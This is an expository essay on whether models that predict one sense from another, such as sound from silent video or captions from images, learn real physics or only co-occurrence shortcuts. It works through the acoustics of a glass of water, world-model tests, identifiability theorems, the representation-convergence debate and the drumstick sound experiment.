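# Do Models That Predict One Sense from Another Understand the Physical World?

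## What the tasks are and what would count as understanding

Cross-modal prediction means training an AI model to produce or identify one kind of signal from another, such as a soundtrack from silent video or a picture from a sentence. Training material is plentiful because most video on the internet comes with sound and many images come with captions, so nobody has to label examples by hand. Film editors can use such models to add sound effects, and search engines can use them to find pictures that fit a phrase. The models also interest researchers because the two signals can record a physical cause and its effect. When a spoon hits a glass, for example, the camera records the impact and the microphone records the sound it makes. A model that learns to predict the sound might learn something about materials, forces and motion, or it might learn only which sights and sounds tend to occur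 together.

### Tasks and training methods

In sound-from-video generation, the model receives silent footage and has to supply the audio. Owens, Isola and colleagues (2015) set this task in *Visually Indicated Sounds*, using footage of a drumstick hitting and scratching everyday objects. A captioning model receives an image, such as a photograph of a half-full glass, and produces a sentence, such as "a glass of water on a table". Other models generate images or video from text, and the newest of these also generate sound. One prompt that Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) used in *Do Joint Audio-Video Generation Models Understand Physics?* describes a person who blows across an empty bottle, pours in some water and blows again, this time at a clearly higher pitch. Two commercial systems, Kling 3.0 Omni and Veo 3.1, showed the scene but did not produce the described sound.

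Matching tasks require no generation. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark called IntPhys-X. The model gets a clip in one modality (one kind of signal, such as video without sound) and must pick the clip in the other modality that came from the same event.

Three training methods recur across these tasks. The first, contrastive training, suits matching. The model turns every image and caption into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists for true pairs more similar and those for mismatched pairs less similar. The model needs only enough detail to tell the pairs apart. If the other photographs show only dogs and bridges, for example, it can match a photograph of a glass to its caption without registering the water level.

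Generative training makes the model produce the missing signal itself. Many current generators start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the video or the text. *Benchmarking Single-Factor Physical Video-to-Audio Generation* (Li, Gururani and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method for generating sound from video, which adds a visual input to a model that already turns text into audio. Such a model can get physical information from the pixels or the words.

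In joint-embedding prediction, a model predicts a learned summary of what is missing rather than the raw signal. In JEP-AV, the system that Villar-Corrales and colleagues built at Meta, a "student" network receives a clip with parts hidden, while a "teacher", a slowly changing copy of the student, receives all of it. For every half second of the clip, the student predicts the teacher's summary of the sound from the picture, and the teacher's summary of the picture from the sound. The model therefore need not use capacity on hiss or camera grain, but the summary may also leave out physical information. Yann LeCun, the best-known advocate of the method, holds that reconstructing pixels wastes capacity. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, agrees that exact pixels should not be the final goal, but still values reconstruction as a way to find out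 what a summary has lost.

### Two readings of a good prediction

On one view, good prediction requires implicit physical knowledge. Owens and colleagues distinguished sounds that accompany a scene, like gulls at a beach, from sounds that the visible event causes. For the second kind, they wrote, an algorithm "has to know about the physical properties of what it is seeing". The argument is that stiffness, density, shape and force determine the sound of an impact, so a model that gets the sound right must have recovered those properties in some form. Li, Gururani and colleagues also start from the premise that a sound generator "must implicitly simulate the physical processes that produce sound", but they doubt that current generators do.

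On the rival reading, a model only needs to learn which sights and sounds occur together. Shiny curved things clink and cushions thud, and with enough examples a model can supply the right noise without representing stiffness or any other physical property. Owens and colleagues' own description also fits this reading. They said that their model learns about materials from "statistical regularities in the raw audiovisual signal" and infers the kind of sound an action would normally make. In The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), Benjamin Spiegel makes a general argument about language models that applies here. He argues that training for prediction keeps whatever helps the prediction, so if something easier to learn than a model of the world is sufficient, the network will probably learn that. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, use the term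 "visual conflation" for the mistake of inferring from realistic video that a model grasps physical causes.

Much of the disagreement is about what "accurate" means. If a model predicted the right sound for every physically possible event, including events nobody has filmed, its success would be hard to explain unless it represented some physics. Accurate prediction on videos like those in its training set is much weaker evidence. Identifiability theorems make this point precise by giving the conditions under which data determine the variables that produced them. A network can also represent some physical variables and rely on rough associations for the rest.

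### A glass of water

A tall glass and a tap are enough to show the difference. While water runs in, the air above it resonates like an organ pipe with one closed end. The air stands still at the water surface and moves most at the rim, so the wavelength is four times the length of the air column, L, and the pitch is

f = c / 4L

where c is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second. With 20 cm of air the formula gives 429 Hz. With 10 cm it gives 858 Hz, an octave higher. Bagad, Tapaswi and colleagues (2024), in *The Sound of Water*, add the usual correction for the opening, which lengthens the column by 0.62 times the radius. For a glass of 3 cm radius the two figures become 392 and 723 Hz, so the rise falls a little short of an octave.

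The sound of pouring water contains enough information to estimate the water level. Bagad and colleagues trained a network to estimate the length of the air column in cylindrical vessels from audio alone, and it came within 0.60 cm. But they built the resonance equation into the training, so their result doesn't show that a model trained on ordinary video would learn to find the water level unaided.

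Now turn off the tap and strike the side of the glass with a spoon. The wall vibrates this time, and the water next to it has to move too. The glass is as stiff as before but has more mass to push, so it vibrates more slowly and the pitch drops. Terwagne and Bush (2011), in *The Tibetan Singing Bowl*, measured the drop in a metal bowl and give a formula for it, which A. P. French first worked out for wine glasses:

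(f₀ / f)² ≈ 1 + 0.25 × (ρ_liquid / ρ_wall) × (R / a) × (h / H)⁴

Here f₀ is the pitch of the empty vessel, f the pitch when the liquid stands at height h in a vessel of height H, R the radius, a the wall thickness, and the ρ terms are densities. Suppose a drinking glass has a radius of 3 cm and a wall 1 mm thick, and its material is 2.5 times as dense as water. Filling it to the brim makes the right-hand side 4, so the pitch halves. Filling it halfway lowers the pitch of the struck glass by only about 8 per cent, or about a semitone and a half, because of the fourth power. The same half glass of water raises the pitch of the pouring sound by most of an octave.

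Measurements show that a glass's tone gets lower as liquid is added. G. Lombardi, in *The Sounds of Teacups and Glasses* (2019), recorded a tapped brandy glass and found that its pitch dropped about an octave from empty to full. *Variations on a theme by a singing wineglass* (2005) also reports that the tone falls, and that the added-mass explanation needs some changes to cover a couple of odd effects.

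A model trained on thousands of kitchen videos could easily learn that a fuller container makes a higher-pitched sound. This rule is right for pouring and for blowing across a bottle, where less air means a higher note, but wrong for striking. Such a rule is a shortcut, a cue that gives the right answer on the training or test data but fails when its link to the true cause breaks. A cruder failure is category recall, in which the model recognises a glass and produces a typical clink regardless of the water level.

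People use the same shortcut. The University of Illinois physics department corrected its answer about tapped glasses on a question-and-answer page, *Musical Glasses* (2007), after a ten-year-old tried the experiment for a science fair and wrote in to complain. The staff member who made the correction guessed that a colleague had been thinking of blowing across a bottle. Lombardi quotes another website that justified the wrong answer by saying that a full cup leaves less wall free to vibrate. One wrong answer therefore cannot prove that a model, or a physicist, doesn't understand the subject. A pattern of errors across many controlled changes is better evidence.

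One right answer is not decisive either. A model could memorise two rules, that pitch rises with the water level when a cup is being filled and falls with it when the cup is struck, without representing mass or air. Those rules would fail in other cases. Lombardi found that a full cup tapped on the bottom and the same cup tapped on the side had almost no frequencies in common, which fits his view that a tap on the bottom makes the water column ring. Freshly aerated water lowered the main resonance of the bottom tap from about 3,300 Hz to 1,200 Hz. A causal physical model might predict such results because it represents what is vibrating and what it has to move, which the two memorised rules do not.

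### The quarrel over "world model" and "understanding"

Many researchers would say that a network with such a causal model has a "world model", but they disagree about what the term means. The survey *World Models* (2026) notes that in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward, it has a fairly precise meaning: a learned model of how situations change, combined with a reward predictor, which an agent can use to plan. People now also apply the term to video generators that do not model actions or rewards. The survey would separate predictive world models, which forecast the results of actions, from generative world simulators, which produce realistic footage. Fei-Fei Li divides world models into renderers, simulators and planners. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* defines a world model as a compression of how the physical world changes state, made with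 limited computing resources, and argues that prediction should serve understanding, not the reverse.

Two proposals from 2025 are more useful here because an experimenter can apply them. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, look inside the network. Let w be the state of the world, α(w) the camera's recording of it, and f₁ the first part of the network's computation, which ends in a set of internal activations. The network contains a world model if some simple function g can read from those activations the same simplified description φ(w) that a person would give of the scene:

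g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

For the glass, φ(w) might be the water level. This definition requires only a representation of the current state. The network doesn't have to simulate actions, so a model that adds sound to video can qualify. But accurate output is not enough. A program could perfectly predict every next board position in noughts and crosses by looking up the moves so far in a table, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg see no point in saying that such a program has a model of the game.

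In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test a trained model's behaviour instead of examining its activations. They give it small amounts of data from new tasks and observe how it fills in the gaps. If it has learned a particular world model, it should treat two inputs alike when they correspond to the same underlying state and differently when they do not. They object to relying on activations because a simple function can often read several different descriptions from the same activations, so finding one does not show that the network uses it. This objection is fair, and it is the reason for testing both activations and behaviour.

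Some examples from philosophy suggest that even a perfect world model would fall short of understanding. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, borrow Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer made of falling dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. When the number is 641, one particular domino never falls. An observer who tracks every domino can say that its neighbours never fell either, but the useful explanation is that 641 is prime. Likewise, someone can picture electrons jumping between orbits in Bohr's atom without knowing that Bohr proposed the jumps to explain why atoms emit light at distinct frequencies. One could reply that "641 is prime" is just another state for the world model to track. Gupta and Pruthi answer that a framework that counts any abstraction as a state explains less and is harder to refute. They argue that having a world model is the wrong measure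 of understanding, not that AI systems cannot understand.

This objection matters less for the glass than it might seem. Someone who knows what is vibrating, how stiff it is and how much mass it moves can predict sounds that nobody has heard yet. They may still lack what Gupta and Pruthi want, a sense of why the explanation takes the form it does, but plenty of people can tune a set of musical glasses without it.

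Spiegel makes a different objection, that combining modalities does not supply the understanding that comes from having a body and acting on things. He adds that contrastive training assumes one right partner for each item, when one image can have many correct captions and one instruction can have many correct executions. The glass example partly supports him, since a photograph of a half-full glass fits both the rising gurgle of filling it and the lowered ring of striking it. Video removes much of that ambiguity because it shows the tap filling the glass or the spoon striking it. His point about action seems stronger to me.

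The ten-year-old settled the question by adding water, changing nothing else, and striking again. Ordinary footage seldom contains such a controlled comparison.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think that asking whether a network "understands" is likely to cause misunderstanding. Experiments can answer the narrower questions below.

### Four tests

Taken together, these proposals yield four tests, each of which a model can pass or fail for a given physical variable:

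1. Readable: a simple function can recover the variable from the model's internal activations.
2. Used: changing the variable inside the model changes the output to match.
3. Responsive: when the variable changes in the input and everything else stays fixed, the output changes in the physically correct direction.
4. Transferable: the response remains correct outside the training data.

Researchers test readability with a probe, a small model trained to read a quantity, such as water level, from another model's frozen activations. A successful probe can mean very little, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg ask that a function as simple as the probe not be able to read the variable directly from either the input or the output. Pouring makes both conditions hard to meet. With a fixed camera, the water level is visible as the height of the water line in the frame. The wavelength of the pouring sound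 also grows in step with the air column, so anyone who measures the pitch of a correct soundtrack can work out the level. The wall thickness of a struck glass would be a better quantity to probe.

Researchers can also read a variable from a network's activations when the network doesn't use it. For example, the network may represent the water level in one group of activations but compute the sound from another. To test for this, researchers change the variable inside the network and check whether the output changes. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a 2017 network that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The equivalent test for the glass would be to keep the video the same and change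 the internal water level from half to full. The pouring sound should then rise in pitch and the struck note should fall.

A network can have a readable water level and use it, yet still predict the wrong sound. If it had learned that a fuller glass makes a higher note, it would give the wrong note for a struck glass. Testing whether the sound responds correctly to a change in the scene catches this error. Li, Gururani and colleagues film pairs of clips that differ in one factor, such as how full a jar is, and check only whether the generated sound shifts the right way, since no model could know the exact pitch of an unfamiliar jar. Conversely, a lookup table with the right note for every filmed water level would respond correctly but contain no water level to read. So passing a later one of the four tests does not guarantee passing the earlier ones.

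Transfer concerns out-of-distribution data, which differ from the training data in a stated way, such as a new speed, a new material or a new combination of familiar features. The difference has to be stated because every new clip is unfamiliar in some way. For the glass, it could be striking when the training videos contained only pouring, or a wall twice as thick. Under French's formula, the thicker wall should shrink the drop in pitch from empty to full from an octave to about eight semitones. A model that had memorised the rule "struck and fuller means lower" would get the direction right but could get the size of the change badly wrong. Vafa and colleagues similarly found that a network they had trained on planetary orbits predicted paths accurately, even in solar systems it had never seen. But when they adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, the forces it predicted did not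 follow Newton's law.

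## What accurate prediction can and cannot prove

Training a model to predict a silent clip's soundtrack pushes it to match the probability of each possible sound given what the clip shows. Any model that reproduces those probabilities gets the best possible score, however it computes them, so a lookup table could score as well as a simulation of how the objects in the clip vibrate.

To predict Y from X accurately, the model also doesn't need anything that X does not reveal about Y. If the camera can't show how thick a glass is, the ideal predictor spreads its probability over the notes that glasses that look like it usually make. It doesn't have to represent thickness as the reason for the spread.

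### A small physical effect behind a large category effect

Suppose that one number, y, describes how bright an impact sounds (how much of its energy lies at high frequencies), and that

y = m + 0.5x + noise

The term m is +2 for metal and −2 for wood, the two material categories, which are equally common. The variable x is a physical property that varies between objects within each category, such as wall thickness, scaled to have a variance of 1. The noise has a variance of 0.25. The three terms are independent, so the total variance is 4.5, the sum of 4 from the category, 0.5² × 1 = 0.25 from x and 0.25 from the noise.

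| What the model uses | Variance explained, all objects | Variance explained, metal objects only |
|---|---|---|
| Category | 4 / 4.5 = 89% | 0% |
| Category and physics | 4.25 / 4.5 = 94% | 0.25 / 0.5 = 50% |

A model that can tell metal from wood but ignores thickness explains 89 per cent of the variance, and no model can explain more than 94. Learning the material removes 4 units of squared error, sixteen times as much as learning the effect of thickness. A network with spare capacity and plenty of data still gains by learning about thickness, but one that stops training early, or that would need a lot of computation to work out thickness from pixels, may never do so. A benchmark that mixes materials has the same weakness, because a score of 89 looks much like a score of 94. The difference is obvious only when the test compares objects made of the same material.

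The choice of loss also matters. If training scores the model's probabilities instead of its squared error, knowing the category improves the score by just under one bit per sound and knowing the physics improves it by half a bit, a much more even split than under squared error. The numbers in this example are invented, and only measurement can show how well real material labels predict real sounds.

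### Seeing a difference and making one

So far thickness and material have been independent. Suppose instead that the metal objects in the training clips also tend to be thicker, with a correlation of 0.8 between x and the category, and that paint hides the material from the camera. The best straight-line prediction now adds 2.1 units of brightness for each unit of thickness. Thickness itself contributes 0.5 of that, and the other 1.6 (2 × 0.8) arises because a thicker object is more likely to be metal. The 2.1 is correct as a prediction, but making a wooden bowl one unit thicker raises its brightness by only 0.5.

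Making the bowl thicker is an intervention, a change that someone imposes from outside. Researchers write do(x = 1) for setting x to 1. Noticing that x happens to be 1 is an observation. Observational data do not generally determine what an intervention would do, because different mechanisms can produce identical data. Take two normally distributed quantities, X and Y, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. X might cause Y, Y might cause X, or a hidden Z might cause both. All three mechanisms can generate the same pairs of values, so collecting more pairs would not show which mechanism produced them. Under all three, Y averages 1.6 when X happens to be 2. But if someone forces X to be 2, Y averages 1.6 under the first mechanism and 0 under the other two.

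Video and sound usually fit the third pattern, since the picture does not cause the noise and a hidden event produces both. For example, painting a wooden spoon silver changes the footage but barely changes the clatter. A model that gets P(Y | X) exactly right has learned how two effects of the hidden event vary together, but many different accounts of that event may fit the same relationship.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) restates the causal hierarchy theorem, a general result that even perfect knowledge of what one would observe is almost always insufficient to answer every question about interventions. Extra assumptions can make those questions answerable in particular cases. Footage also shows people filling, tilting and striking things, which are interventions of a sort, but a person may change several things at once. For example, a cook who fills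 a glass may also move it, turn off the extractor fan and start talking.

### What the positive theorems guarantee

Theorists have proved several results in the opposite direction, including identifiability theorems about recovering hidden variables from data. This work starts from a negative result that Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999. If an unknown nonlinear process mixes hidden variables into observations, nobody can recover the variables from independent samples of those observations without further assumptions.

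A second modality can supply the missing constraint. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) divides the hidden variables into three kinds. Content variables are the same for both signals in a pair. Style variables influence both signals but may differ between them. The third kind affects only one signal, such as background noise in a microphone recording. One unknown function turns the relevant variables into an image, and a different function turns them into text or sound.

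Daunhawer and colleagues then study an idealised form of contrastive training, in which the model compares each true pair with an unlimited number of mismatched ones. One part of the loss pulls the codes for the two halves of a pair together, so the codes must leave out anything that differs between the halves. The other part spreads the codes out as evenly as possible, which prevents the model from discarding the content too by giving every input the same code. They prove that at the minimum of this loss the code is an invertible function of the content, so it contains all of the content and nothing else.

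The proof needs quite strong assumptions:

- Each signal determines all the hidden variables behind it, through a smooth and invertible function.
- The content matches exactly within every pair.
- The hidden variables are continuous, and their probability density is positive almost everywhere.
- The designer knows how many content variables there are.
- Training reaches the minimum of the idealised loss.

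In simulations that met most of these conditions, a regression could recover the content from the codes almost perfectly (R² between 0.95 and 1.00) but could not recover the signal-specific variables at all. A harder test used computer-rendered scenes with captions that described an object's shape and position. The codes kept the shape and position but mostly discarded the object's rotation, the spotlight's position and the background colour, which only the images showed. Contrary to the theorem, they also kept some information about how the captions were phrased. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being discrete, which violates the theorem's continuity assumption. Material categories, like the m in the example above, are also discrete.

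The invertibility assumption is the difficult one for the glass of water, because it requires the footage to determine every variable that the theorem counts as content. If the camera can't reveal how thick the glass wall is, thickness is not content, and the ideal code omits it even though thickness changes the sound.

The guarantee is also weak because it holds only "up to an invertible function." A code for water level and striking force could store their sum and difference, or a far more tangled pair of numbers, and still satisfy the theorem. No single number in the code has to correspond to the water level, and the result does not show how one variable affects another. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gets a more specific result by adding more signals, each of which may depend on only some of the hidden variables. Its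 example is a patient with an X-ray showing a broken bone, an MRI scan showing damage to nearby tissue, and a blood test showing an infection. Contrastive training can recover, as a block, the variables that any subset of the signals shares. If two signals share variables 1, 2, 3 and 5 but all four share only 1 and 2, comparing the blocks separates 1 and 2 from 3 and 5. A variable that forms a block by itself is recovered separately, though still on an unknown scale.

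*Aligned, yet distinct* (2026) extends the result for shared variables to any number of modalities, using a loss whose computation grows only in proportion to that number. Its proof, too, applies to the idealised loss, while its experiments use the finite version. A trained network has seen finite data, has probably not reached the minimum of the loss, and works on signals that are rarely invertible. The theorems therefore show what contrastive training could recover if their assumptions held, and someone still has to examine a particular network to find out what it recovered.

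Richens and Everitt study how an agent behaves rather than how it was trained. The agent sees part of its environment and makes a decision, and its regret is how far it falls short of the best possible decision rule. The agent is told about any changes to the environment, which are "local" interventions, such as fixing a variable or shifting it by a constant, and random mixtures of these. If the agent has zero regret under all of them, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the true causal model of everything that affects its success.

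For example, an agent must bet, at equal stakes, on whether a struck glass will ring high or low. With probability p the experimenter substitutes a low note, and otherwise empties the glass before striking it. If q is the chance that an emptied glass rings high, the chance of a high note is (1 − p) × q. An optimal agent stops betting on "high" when this falls below one half, so if the agent switches at p = 0.375, q must be 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. The experimenter can therefore infer the effect of emptying the glass from the agent's bets alone. The proof applies this method to every relevant variable.

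The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, which excludes a few finely balanced cases. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, as when predicting a soundtrack, and that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. Imperfect agents reveal an approximate causal model, which may omit weak causal links. When an agent's regret is small, the errors in the model grow in proportion to that regret. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can keep its regret low.

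This is the best theoretical support for the view that good prediction requires physical knowledge, but the condition is very demanding. To apply it to a network that adds sound to video, one would first have to show that the network does well under all such interventions on all the relevant variables, which would already answer most of the original question. Accuracy on held-out clips from the same source is far from enough to show this. Richens and Everitt also point out that an incentive to learn a causal model does not guarantee that training will produce one. If the training data do not determine the causal structure, the agent cannot learn it and cannot generalise across these interventions.

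The theorem concerns the information contained in the agent's decisions, which the agent need not store as an internal variable for water level. A complete table of the best decision for every intervention would satisfy the theorem. Perhaps the most useful implication for experimenters is that a network without a causal model will do badly on at least one intervention, which they can try to find.

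### Aligning two signals or predicting one from the other

Even when video and sound share a physical variable, a trained model may not retain it, and the training method affects whether it does. *When to Align, When to Predict* (Van Assel, Regev and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods. Alignment, which includes contrastive training, gives paired items similar codes. Prediction compresses one signal into a short code and reconstructs the other from it.

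Their analysis uses a simple linear model with a "signal", which the researcher wants, and "nuisance", which the researcher does not want but which may also correlate across the two modalities. Each method gives every component a strength and keeps the strongest ones. Alignment first rescales both modalities, so only correlation counts. Prediction does not rescale the target, so a component that accounts for a lot of the target's variance has an advantage. For a signal with shared variance κ² and noise variances γ_x in the source and γ_y in the target, the strengths are

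alignment: κ² / √((κ² + γ_x)(κ² + γ_y))

prediction: κ² / √(κ² + γ_x)

A nuisance component's strength under alignment is ν, its correlation across the modalities. Under prediction, its strength is ν times its standard deviation in the target.

These formulas fit the earlier example if the physics is the signal and the material category is the nuisance. Suppose one feature of the sound carries the category, another carries the physics and the noise, and the video shows the physics without error. Then κ² = 0.25, γ_x = 0 and γ_y = 0.25, so the physics has a strength of 0.71 under alignment and 0.50 under prediction. If the code has room for only one component, the result depends on the category.

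| Correlation of category across video and sound | Variance of category in the sound | Strength of category under alignment | Strength of category under prediction | Which method keeps the physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Neither |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Alignment only |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.45 | Prediction only |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Both |

These four outcomes are the regions of what Van Assel and colleagues call a phase diagram. The first row is the original example, where both methods use the whole code for the category because it is easy to see and dominates the sound. A longer code would also have room for the physics. The diagram also suggests why joint-embedding prediction might help. A learned summary of the sound can reduce the variance of the nuisance, which moves the problem from the upper rows of the table towards the lower ones.

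Prediction can reach a lower error than alignment even when its code captures the wrong component, because the error measure does not distinguish the variable a researcher cares about from other sources of variance.

Experiments with deep networks mostly agree with the linear theory. In one experiment, two virtual cameras viewed the same object, whose shape was the signal and whose position was the nuisance. Alignment lost the shape when the positions matched perfectly across the two views and did better as the positions diverged. Prediction captured the shape when the positions matched perfectly and did worse as they diverged. Its success with matched positions contradicts the linear theory. Van Assel and colleagues attribute it to the size of the code, which had room for both shape and position.

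In a test on real physical quantities, a network learned to predict a star's changing brightness, as recorded by the Kepler space telescope, from the star's spectrum. Its code predicted surface gravity almost as well as the spectrum alone did (R² of 0.976 against 0.977). When the network predicted the spectrum from brightness instead, R² was only 0.639. With brightness data from another telescope, TESS, neither method beat the spectrum alone on any of three properties. The direction of prediction and the quality of the instrument therefore both matter. The guarantees cover only linear models with unlimited data.

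### Do separately trained models converge on reality?

A more ambitious argument starts from similarities between models that never saw paired data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that as networks improve, their internal representations converge on "a shared statistical model of reality", whatever kind of data they learned from. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and the hypothesis is that good models recover the reality behind them. If a language model and a vision model independently arrived at the same representation, a natural explanation would be that their data come from the same world.

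Huh and colleagues support the idea with a proof about an idealised world of discrete events. A contrastive learner sees observations that occur close together in time and learns to tell them from random pairs. At its optimum, the similarity between two observations a and b equals, up to a constant,

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

The pointwise mutual information of two events is the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. If every modality records every event without losing any information, these probabilities are the same for images, words and sounds, and all the learners converge.

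The proof is convincing on its own terms, but the learners converge on a table of co-occurrences, which is close to what they learn on the sceptical reading of cross-modal prediction. Huh and colleagues allow that an "event" may be any variable that indexes the observations, with no further physical meaning. They also acknowledge that real modalities lose information. No picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and captions seldom give the thickness of a glass.

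Huh and colleagues' main measurement uses 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, a vision model picks out the ten most similar images, and a language model picks out the ten captions most similar to that image's caption. The score is the average overlap between the two lists, as a fraction from 0 to 1. Better language models had higher scores, but the highest was 0.16, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. The researchers left open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

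Several groups have since remeasured how similar models are. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. Wider layers produce higher chance similarity on some measures, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the image–caption pairs, recomputed the scores and used the results as a baseline. One common measure, centred kernel alignment, compares all the pairwise similarities in a dataset at once. Its correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for the overlap between neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the overall geometry, and they named this the Aristotelian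 hypothesis.

When neighbour lists are drawn from only 1,024 images, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that shared a modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. In one example, the vision model matches a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches the photograph's caption with one about the same make of car. Agreement held steady when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, which suggests that the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

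Longer captions helped, but there was little further gain beyond 100 to 250 words. The original trend also did not continue for recent language models when Koepke and colleagues ranked them by tests of reasoning and knowledge. A smaller comparison of language models with an audio model showed essentially no trend, perhaps partly because the recordings had short captions.

The details that matter for the glass of water, its fullness and the thickness of its wall, vary within a category. In the earlier example, a vision model and a sound model that both registered only whether an object was metal or wood would sort every object into the same two groups, and neither would represent thickness.

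The critics also disagree with one another. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once by comparing neighbour lists at small scale with distances at large scale. As a large-scale counterpart to the neighbour lists, it uses a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that joins all the items. Better models also agreed more about these links, but much less about their lengths.

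Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, compared all four studies and argue that much of the conflict arises because their measures differ in strictness. In the vision and language models they examined, about 88 per cent of the shared links in the spanning trees joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the large-scale measure mostly repeats the small-scale one. They also showed that the shuffling correction can remove a trend when researchers apply it to the best match over many layers. At fixed layers the trend kept its direction, so they regard convergence on the overall geometry as an open question. They attribute the collapse on larger collections at least partly to scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours among millions lie much closer to it than its ten nearest among a thousand. This is compatible with what Koepke and colleagues found. Models of the same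 modality continued to agree far more often under the same finer comparison, so image and text models do seem to disagree about detail.

The cause of any alignment is also unsettled. Mashiah, Talmon and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Augmentation-based SSL Objectives Induce Cross-Modal Alignment*, trace it to a common form of training on a single modality, in which a model learns to give altered copies of the same item similar representations. They show that a model that does this well must be highly aligned with other modalities. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what the representations are converging to, and that measured similarity depends on the test data as well as the models.

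A higher score would not show what the representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes this objection using the disjunction problem, an old puzzle in the philosophy of mind. If a mental state occurs both when someone sees a horse and when they mistake a cow for a horse at dusk, it is hard to say why the state means "horse" and not "horse or cow at dusk". Measures based on how representations vary together cannot resolve the ambiguity. If an image model and a sound model both have an activation that rises as a glass fills, that activation might stand for the water level or for anything else that rose with it in the training clips.

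## Evidence from convincing output

Similar activations don't show what two models have learned, so many researchers judge a model by its output instead. The simplest test is whether people mistake a predicted sound or a generated video for a real one.

### The drumstick experiment

Owens and colleagues ran this test for sound in 2015. They filmed themselves hitting, scratching and poking things with a drumstick, and collected 977 videos containing 46,577 actions. A drumstick makes the sounds in a consistent way and hides little of the scene, so the footage also shows what happens after the blow, such as a cushion denting or gravel scattering. They called the dataset Greatest Hits, and researchers were still using it in 2026 to look for physical variables inside newer models. Online workers labelled the material in about 62 per cent of the impacts, but the network never trained on those labels.

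An image network first turned each moment of video into a list of numbers, using a colour frame and three successive greyscale frames that capture motion. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from one time step to the next, then predicted the sound's energy in each of 42 frequency bands, 90 times a second. To produce audio, the system found the training recording with the most similar features and played it, so listeners heard a real drumstick impact from a different video.

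Participants watched an impact twice, once with its own sound and once with a substitute, and picked the version they thought was real. They would pick a perfect substitute half the time. They picked the network's choice 40.0 per cent of the time, compared with 33.8 per cent for the best image-matching method, which copied the sound of the most similar-looking training clip, and 19.8 per cent for a random impact sound.

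These results do not show whether the network inferred anything about the particular object or only recognised its material. Owens and colleagues ran a second study to separate these possibilities, in which they gave some methods the correct material label and restricted them to training sounds of that material.

| Method | Chosen over the real sound, no label | Chosen over the real sound, correct material given |
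|---|---|---|
| Full system | 39.6% | 41.8% |
| Image matching | 32.8% | 38.2% |
| Random impact sound | 20.6% | 35.4% |

A random sound of the correct material did nearly as well as the full system, closing 14.8 of the 19 points between a random sound and the network's choice. Category recall would therefore produce most of the network's success. The remaining four points are statistically reliable, and the network gained them without a material label, so it had picked up something besides the broad material. That could be a physical property such as stiffness, but it could also be the difference between a hit and a scratch, or between a metal railing and a metal pan. Image matching with the correct label, which only copies the sound of a clip that looks similar, came within about a point and a half of the full system, roughly the margin of error.

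Listeners' expectations also affected the results. Owens and colleagues noticed that people often chose the substitute when it was "simple and prototypical", such as a plain thud, and the real sound was complex. Striking a pile of leaves, for example, also disturbs the dirt and stones underneath, so the recording can sound odd. Another version of the system shaped white noise into sounds. Listeners preferred this noise to the real recording 62 per cent of the time for dirt, but only 18 per cent for metal. The recording is correct by definition, so a rate above 50 per cent means the noise was closer to what people expected dirt to sound like. In such a test, a model that produces the typical sound of a category can beat one that correctly predicts an unusual sound.

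Acoustic measurements avoid this problem. The network's predicted sounds correlated with the real ones at 0.47 for brightness and 0.44 for loudness, compared with about 0.2 on both for image matching. But these figures pool all the materials, so a network could achieve much of the correlation by telling rock from cloth.

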